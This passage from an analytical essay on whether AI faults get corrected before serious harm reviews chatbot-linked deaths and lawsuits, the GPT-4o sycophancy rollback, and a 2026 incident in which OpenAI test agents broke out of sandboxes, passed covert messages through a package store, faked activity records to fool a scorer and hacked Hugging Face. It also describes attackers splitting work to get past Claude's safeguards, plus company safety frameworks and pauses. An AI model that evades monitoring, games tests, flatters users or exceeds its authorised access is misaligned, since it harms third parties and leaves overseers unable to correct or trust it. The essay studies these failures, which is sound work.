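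The reporting system has serious gaps even for cars. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The IIHS study counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another operator, but without mileage nobody can tell whether those companies drove safely. Waymo's record therefore describes one company that kept operating after Uber and Cruise gave up, not the industry as a whole.

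Companies also write their own crash descriptions. Jang found that the language model classed 18% of crashes in which an airbag had deployed as not worth reporting to the police, because the description left out the airbag, which was recorded only elsewhere in the form. IIHS president David Harkey said current data collection "isn’t good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Waymo says it now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so that expansion has already begun.

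Frontier models lack most of these advantages. Their developers don't need a permit for each city, and there is no standard unit of use comparable to a mile. People may also use the same model for homework and for medical emergencies, so a low average failure rate could hide a high rate in the conversations that matter most.

### Chatbots and the deaths of users

Chatbot failures often happen with only the user present. The public has learned about the worst ones mostly from families who read the conversations after a death and then sued. Their complaints are allegations, and the companies dispute them.

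Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots that play characters on the service Character.AI. In October 2024 Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. She alleged that the product had drawn her son into a harmful emotional and sexual relationship and had failed to respond properly when he talked about suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, finding only that the claims could succeed if her allegations were true. In January 2026 the two sides told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

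Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and later discussed suicide with it. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had given him instructions and encouragement and that the company had put profits ahead of children's safety. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It argued that Raine had misused the product and broken its terms, and that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began when he was 11, years before he used it. His full conversations are under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's account.

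Raine's breach of the terms of service is weak evidence about whether the safeguards were adequate, because a teenager in crisis is a foreseeable user and a rule in the terms does not prevent anyone from using the product. His earlier suicidal thoughts are more relevant because they bear on what would have happened without ChatGPT. But the chatbot could still have contributed, since a vulnerable person may be easier to harm.

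Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit on behalf of Soelberg's estate. The judge decided only that it could proceed alongside a state suit on behalf of Adams's estate, which the state court had combined with a dozen other cases. He noted that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death may be a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents some of the families, announced three more suits against OpenAI.

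One of the three is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, that it knew his age, and that nobody alerted them. If this account is true, the case is especially important because OpenAI had introduced protections for teenagers the previous year.

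The dates of the three teenagers' cases show how long the safeguards took. The warning in the first row is the death of a Belgian man, which his widow blamed on a chatbot in a different app.

| Death | Earlier public warning | Date of death | Safeguard | Time from death to safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer | Belgian case, March 2023 | February 2024 | Crisis messages, by October 2024; ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, November 2025 | About 8 months; 21 months |
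| Adam Raine | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | April 2025 | Parental controls and tighter rules for teenagers, September 2025 | About 5 months |
| Mathias Habib | Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | April 2026 | The 2025 protections were already in place | None |

Six months before Raine died, OpenAI had a warning from a lawsuit over another company's chatbot. A careful competitor would have asked whether its own chatbot had the same fault. OpenAI added safeguards within weeks of the Raine lawsuit, in response to it, which suggests that it could have built them earlier and that it responded more to being sued itself than to a competitor being sued. This is some evidence that liability leads companies to add safeguards, though in this case only after a user had died.

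The new protections were also incomplete. Parental controls help only if a parent sets them up and the teenager uses the linked account. Thubron reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, but relaxed its restrictions on mental health conversations a month later. Relaxing them may have been sensible, because refusing to talk to someone in distress could also do harm. But users can't assume a safeguard will stay as strict as when the company announced it.

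### Four days to fix a flattering chatbot

OpenAI has corrected at least one fault in ChatGPT within about four days. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the new version was *sycophantic*. It praised bad ideas, agreed with users when they were wrong and encouraged their anger. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions within two days and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

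This is how staged release is supposed to work under the correction forecast. The fault showed up in public, users complained, and OpenAI could withdraw the update because the model ran on its own servers. OpenAI also published an account of its mistake. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because its other tests looked good and the users who had tried the new version seemed to like it.

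OpenAI thought that one cause of the fault was training that gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people often approve of answers that agree with them. Customers' preferences therefore helped cause a fault that their complaints later helped fix. Zuckerberg's argument that nobody will want an agent that is misaligned with them is weaker if users enjoy the misalignment. Someone whose delusions are supported by a chatbot may feel that only the chatbot understands them.

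OpenAI's rollback removed an obvious increase in sycophancy, but the model it restored may already have been dangerous for some people in less obvious ways. Raine died two weeks before the April update, so the flattering version can't have contributed to his death. The lawsuit on behalf of Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions in the weeks before the deaths in August 2025, months after the rollback.

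OpenAI heard about the flattering answers almost at once, partly because users could see the fault, laughed at it and shared examples. But when a conversation slowly goes wrong over months, the person in it may not realise, and nobody else has a reason to complain. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Brief tests would tend to miss such a fault, as would users who try a new version for a few days.

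### Did harm to individuals come first?

For driverless cars, harm at level two clearly came before effective safeguards. Investigators had the vehicles' data and could reconstruct how Uber's software failed to respond to Herzberg. In the Cruise case, a human driver caused the first impact, but the taxi's software caused the dragging by making the car pull over. The later safety record shows that a technology can hurt people early on and still become safer than what it replaces.

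The order of events is similar for chatbots, but causation is much less certain. Companies added their main protections for teenagers after Setzer and Raine had died. No court is known to have found that a chatbot caused either death or the harm in the other cases described here, and a settlement does not establish causation. Habib's family say that a police investigation identified long philosophical conversations with AI as a contributing factor.

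The number of users makes it hard to infer causation from deaths alone. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, when OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of them, more than a million people, had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Worldwide, about 9 people per 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users were typical, about 70,000 of them would die this way in a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would have talked to it about their plans. A small number of such cases could therefore occur whether the chatbot harms people, makes no difference, or even prevents more deaths than it causes.

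Conversation records can still provide strong evidence about a particular person. If a chatbot discouraged a boy from telling his parents and then helped him make a plan, it would be reasonable to conclude that the chatbot contributed, even though nobody can prove what he would otherwise have done. Courts often decide causation on this kind of evidence, but they have not yet done so in these cases, and much of the evidence is not public.

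One death after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's protections for teenagers would not prove them ineffective, just as one crash does not prove Waymo's cars unsafe. But no public record shows that the protections have worked in independent tests, and Habib's family are asking for children's access to ChatGPT to stop until its safety is independently verified. The harm-first forecast is therefore probably right about chatbots at level two, if a chatbot contributed to at least one of these deaths.

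Even if every allegation is true, these are separate incidents, so they provide little evidence about level three. But they do show that a fault can go unnoticed in a product with hundreds of millions of users while the company quickly repairs a more visible one.

Developers could produce much better evidence than the lawsuits have. OpenAI could report how many conversations per million involve a user in crisis, and let outside clinicians judge a random sample of the chatbot's answers. It could repeat this for each new model, as IIHS researchers could do for each year of driving. A company that introduced a safeguard gradually could also compare users who had it with users who didn't have it yet. This evidence would show whether a new version was safer than the last, though it wouldn't establish the cause of a particular death.

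## Case reports: cyber incidents of 2025 and 2026

A cyberattack usually leaves records on both the attacker's computers and the victim's, so investigators can often date each step to the minute. Cyber incidents therefore show more directly than the chatbot cases whether people notice and repair faults in time. In some recent incidents, AI agents attacked real systems that nobody had told them to attack, and in others people used AI as a tool.

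The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets.

### The test OpenAI was running

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness.

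Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task can only give up or look for another way to pass, and OpenAI had trained the main model in this test to be highly persistent.

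Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the others. But they all installed software from the same internal package store, so one agent could leave something there for another to find.

### Warnings from May to July

The agents had been misusing the store since the spring. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May, agents had exploited a weakness in the store to reach the internet.

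Around the same time, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. Some employees knew about the board within two weeks, so Zvi's account that OpenAI noticed it only after the attack is not quite right. But as late as 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered.

On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the store, and a security tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and identified the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents kept control for about eight days, until their heavy use crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI then took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses they had used and built a new copy.

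The repair held for less than two days. The new store came online early on 6 July, the cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents reached the internet again. By that evening they had made a new message board by writing messages into folder names. OpenAI had fixed particular weaknesses, but the agents still shared a store and were still given impossible tasks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

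### The attack

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined the board. About 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

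The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, and Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes that they developed a universal cheat for it within four hours. But they had also read the published paper on the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check *how* they had obtained each flag, so they tried to fake their activity records, replace their targets with easier ones and learn how the scorer worked. About 7% of the records METR examined contained faked entries, all of which looked like small trials.

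The agents turned to Hugging Face because they thought it might host records of other test runs. OpenAI describes this as a search for solutions, while METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. OpenAI had never set up the check the agents feared, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out.

On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts, which their owners had accidentally left on the public internet. Early the next morning it uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secret information. After another agent repeated the attack and posted the method on the board, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on one of the servers, and within 13 hours the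 agents had expanded their access from a single server process to administrator level across several groups of servers.

METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the other agents. At least one agent refused and, in reasoning quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called another agent's actions malicious.

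Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, described the agent more mildly. He told Fortune (2026) that it "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Both descriptions can be accurate, since an agent can handle a server carefully even after identifying its access as unauthorized.

### Who noticed

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort real alarms from noise, flagged it. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the first hostile action came on 9 July and the last on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face published an account on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

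The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut the agents out. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why but thinks some outside process ended their runs. Nobody knows how much further the attack would have gone if they had kept running.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, shortly after noon, a security tool warned OpenAI that agents were breaking into its own research systems in a different attack. Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of one of the underlying machines.

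On 20 July, while investigating that attack, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, which it had already done. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) told the public the next day.

OpenAI would probably have made the connection without Hugging Face's announcement, because it had the stolen credentials in its files. But it found them only because of the later attack on its own systems. No alarm at OpenAI had stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

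### The damage

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied credentials, some internal data and four private collections of source code. They also used other people's accounts at two outside services to run code or store files. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and it reported the attack to the police. The company says it found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

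Nobody was hurt, so this was a near miss, level one on the scale of harm. On 13 July, the agents altered a private collection of Hugging Face's source code and proposed a change to it, which never reached the live product. If hostile code had reached the software or models that other companies download from Hugging Face, the damage could have spread to them.

When Hugging Face tried to use commercial frontier models to analyse the attack, their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about relying on restrictions, which can slow defenders as well as attackers.

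### The cause, and how far to trust the account

OpenAI traced the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. During one of the training runs that produced the main model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, and serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

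CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. Security fixes alone may not be enough, because a model that has learned to look for weaknesses will probably keep looking after the known ones are fixed.

OpenAI argues that its customers' agents are much safer. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when OpenAI added the instructions and controls from its coding product. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI produced both results itself while looking for behaviour it already knew about, so they are weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would catch something new.

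METR could not check these claims. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the review to 7–13 July, which left out most of the warnings. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. Some records ran to millions of words, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR can't rule out that the agents misled it.

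One reader on LessWrong wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. METR was more positive, praising OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unedited records and calling the exercise an excellent precedent. METR's account is good evidence of what the agents did that week. The account of the earlier warnings comes only from OpenAI, but it is fairly credible because it makes the company look bad.

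### Other agents that attacked real systems

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one model, Mythos 5, published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

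These cases differ from the Hugging Face attack because the Claude models' instructions described a simulation, so the models could have mistaken a real company for part of it. The agents on OpenAI's message board knew that Hugging Face was outside their task. A correct setup might have prevented Anthropic's breaches without any change to the model, but OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet.

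The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. The log would work somewhat like aviation's reporting system.

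The people affected can wait a long time for a warning. An incident involving Australia's Medicare portal happened on 18 June 2026, but the government did not hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later. Hugging Face could defend itself because it detected the intruder itself. An organisation that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't replace stolen passwords or check its records until somebody tells it.

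### Spies who used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases.

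Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each attack. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that didn't work.

Anthropic is the only source for these percentages, and the share of the work AI did doesn't show how much damage it added. A skilled state group could have attacked the same targets without Claude, though it would have needed more people or more time. Claude's safeguards failed, but Anthropic's monitoring eventually caught the attackers, and the company banned their accounts and warned the victims. Anthropic could not have done this if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers.

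### The attack on Britain's benefits system

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, detected an attack on the evening of 26 November 2026 and took its online services down as a precaution. Its minister, Pat McFadden, said he couldn't yet say what had caused the incident, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026).

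On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that attackers had used AI tools. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* quotes his reason, the "speed and nature of the activity" that officials had observed. This evidence suggests AI was used but doesn't prove it, because attackers have long used ordinary programs that are also very fast.

The government hasn't said which AI tools the attackers used or how. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warns against treating Burnham's assessment as a completed forensic finding. But it also gives a reason to find the assessment plausible, as the National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The Centre says those attacks exploited old weaknesses and did nothing ordinary attackers couldn't do, but were faster, cheaper and more persistent.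 Even if Burnham is right, the same people might have attacked the DWP without AI.

Officials have not named the attackers. A minister has refused to rule out a foreign state, according to a headline in LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*.

The harm so far has been real but limited. The 8.4 million recipients of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, could not use their online accounts for almost six days. The service returned on 2 December, although new claimants still had to prove their identity by phone or in person. State pension and child maintenance accounts came back about a week after the attack, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*. Claimants reported stress, anxiety and insomnia, according to Deschide.md's *Atacul cibernetic de la Departamentul Muncă și Pensii din Marea Britanie*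 ("The cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions").

DWP says that regular payments continued, that it has no evidence of lost customer data, and that it will backdate delayed claims where appropriate. Some people said they had not been paid, but DWP sees no sign that the attack was the cause. DWP makes about 2.5 million payments a day, worth £1.3 billion in total, or roughly £520 each. If the attackers had stopped those payments for even a few days, many people would have struggled to buy food or pay rent.

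The department itself caused most of the disruption by switching off its services to protect them. Burnham said it was following a well-rehearsed plan. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend this kind of resilience, since it limits the damage whether or not the attacker uses AI.

### How long people took to respond

The table compares the dates. The message board at OpenAI has its own row because it was the earliest warning of the attack on Hugging Face.

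| Case | Occurrence | Detection | Disclosure | Time from occurrence to disclosure | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | 2025 | Anthropic, mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | About 2 months from detection | A small number of successful break-ins |
| Message board at OpenAI | 12 May 2026 | OpenAI staff, around 26 May | 5 August | 85 days | Unauthorised use of some Hugging Face accounts |
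| Attack on Hugging Face | 9 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 13 July; traced by OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | 7 days; 12 days | Theft of credentials, code and internal data |
| Claude and three organisations | From April 2026 | Known to Anthropic by 30 July | 30 July | At least 3 months for the earliest | Three breaches |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | – | To the government, 10 September | 84 days | – |
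| DWP | – | DWP, 26 November 2026 | Confirmed as an attack on 28 November | 2 days from detection | Online services down for days |

Hugging Face took about four days to notice the intrusion and shut the agents out. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents 11 days after it began. That was 23 days after the alarm of 27 June and 69 days after the first message on the board. The 11-day figure measures how fast OpenAI handled an emergency, while the two longer figures are closer to the response lag, which starts when a fault first occurs.

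Even the longer lags are short compared with the historical cases, most of which took months or years. They are also fairly short relative to how fast AI is growing. If possible damage doubled every 4 months, as in the earlier illustration, it would grow by about 48% in 69 days and 61% in 84 days. A fault that could have done $200 million of damage at the start could do about $300 million after 69 days or $320 million after 84 days, still well below level three. On these assumptions, people would have time to correct the fault.

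That calculation supports the correction forecast only if the repair works. OpenAI's repair of 6 July failed within two days, so 69 days is how long it took to identify the model responsible and begin a second repair. On 19 July another internal model, which OpenAI had trained differently, found tools that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator control. Shutting down the first model would not have removed those tools.

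### Two readings of the same incidents

People who think correction works can point out that no incident in the table is known to have killed anyone or done a billion dollars of damage. Hugging Face published what it knew within days. OpenAI took responsibility the day after it traced the attack, published an embarrassing account of its mistakes and paused some of its work. Willison notes that the package store's maker fixed eight vulnerabilities in a new version and credited OpenAI with finding them, so other companies that use the software are safer too.

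OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of more models during training and tests, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a problem. It has also changed the rule that failed in June. OpenAI now expects staff responding to a serious alarm to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the responders who identified the message board on 27 June should have stopped the test, which might have prevented the attack.

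Amodei thinks the agents' limited ability kept the damage small. Ability did limit them in places, since METR saw no sign that they ever managed to fool the scorer. The opposing reading is that the damage was small by luck, because the agents were only trying to get a better score on a test. They had enough access to do far more damage, and those with administrator access could probably have deleted data or shut down servers if that had helped raise the score. OpenAI itself expects criminals to use groups of agents like these deliberately, and criminals could give them a harmful goal.

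The record of who found the incidents also favours the forecast that harm will come first, though less clearly than a simple count suggests. An outsider discovered the largest attack by AI agents, and Anthropic disclosed breaches from April only at the end of July. But Anthropic caught the spies, and OpenAI's staff and tools detected the misuse of the store at least three times before the attack. Better detection alone would not have been enough at OpenAI, because the people who saw the early signs did not stop the work.

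Public reports can show that a company has learned from an incident, but not that its new safeguards work. To show that OpenAI's safeguards work, someone with a reason to find faults would have to try to break out of its rebuilt test environment using its most capable current model. People who worked for OpenAI replayed the July attack against the new monitoring, and the company disclosed six more incidents in September.

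## The institutional record: company promises, pauses and laws

OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The correction forecast depends on repairs like this and also on industry norms and rules arriving in time. If they do, a company's promise or a government's law should be in force before models gain the dangerous ability it covers, and should last once keeping it becomes expensive.

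### How a safety framework works

Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they look for in their models and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Each company tests new models for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks and compares the results with a capability threshold. If a model has crossed the threshold, the company must put stronger safeguards in place before continuing with the model.

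OpenAI has two thresholds for a model's cyber ability. If a model reaches the lower one, High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the higher one, Critical, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Axios reported that the company named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model just under seven months later, on 1 September. If the stronger safeguards for a Critical model took a year to build, OpenAI would have had to start before any of its models had reached the High threshold.

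The framework did influence OpenAI's actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. In the second case the threshold worked as it should, since the company acted before releasing the model. But the attack on Hugging Face had come a month earlier, when OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical.

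Altman acknowledged in September that the companies' frameworks had focused mainly on the release of finished models, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. He said OpenAI now prepares safety cases before major training runs as well.

Each company also writes its own framework and judges whether it has complied. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a document for this law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He worries that companies will submit one framework for the law and keep another "for real". Any stronger promises in the second framework would then remain voluntary.

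### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

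A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and the others don't, the most capable models will come from less careful companies. But the new policy allows Anthropic to keep going in a close race, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, as *Racing to the Precipice* argues.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge is the clearest evidence against relying on industry norms. The company made the pledge when keeping it required little sacrifice, and withdrew it as competition tightened and the potential rewards grew. The risk reports may still help outsiders judge the danger, but publishing them doesn't oblige a company to stop.

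### What OpenAI paused and withheld

OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 is better evidence for the correction forecast. In August, the company paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Axios reported that OpenAI stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

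On 20 September, 23 days after that hold ended, another model got past OpenAI's network filters. The internal model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog and used a gap in the filters to consult an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) ("OpenAI strengthens isolation of AIs after improper internet access") reports that monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours, because an automatic stop failed and staff were confused about what had happened.

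That was faster than the five and a half hours in July, but still much slower than OpenAI's new 30-minute rule would require if the alarm counted as serious.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. Teams of agents tried to break out of their sandboxes, with code and hints from researchers, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that other companies also use, so the pause improved security outside OpenAI too. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

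In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. In October, OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

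In late September, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). As the correction forecast predicts, the company found the fault in its own tests and withheld the product before customers could use it. AISI's test of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the simulated network doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed the fault, because AISI had told that model to attack.

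OpenAI put Astra on sale but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The limit gives defenders some time. If open-weight models still trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, people could download one with similar cyber abilities to Astra's between January and April 2027.

### Anthropic's six weeks and 14 days

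On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next frontier model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the start moved by at least six weeks, from November to January, so the company could make the model's weights harder to steal and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

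Anthropic is trying a second measure, a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, but safety and security researchers can use it once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

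These measures are stronger evidence of restraint than a promise because they affect work the company is doing now, but they are hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that the company decides when its safety work is good enough. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule.

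The blog accepts that the delay is probably real. In its October share-sale prospectus, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The earlier disclosure makes the delay more credible, but it also means the delay was not a new decision in November.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced that it would delay training its latest AI model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Tech Trenches cautions that the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason.

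Amodei calls a six-week delay from such measures "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, instead estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's median estimate as only two or three days, though he thinks it is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, and Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research will recover part of the lost time (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

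Lifland expects more from the 14-day rule. He estimates that if Anthropic kept following the rule, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These figures come from the group's own model and are very uncertain.

A waiting period before researchers can use each new model delays research by less than its full length, because they can keep working with the old model. If each new model makes research 1.2 times as fast as the model before it, the work they do during a 14-day wait would have taken about 11.7 days with the new one. They therefore lose about 2.3 days per model, or 14 days over six successive models. With a 75-day wait, they would lose 75 days over the same six models. The rule slows research more when each new model brings a larger speedup.

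### Amodei's plan for legislation

Anthropic's measures are voluntary, and Amodei says that the failure of even one company could put the public at risk. He therefore proposes five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
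3. Outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access would check whether each company's safeguards worked as it described.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later models. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. The law would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

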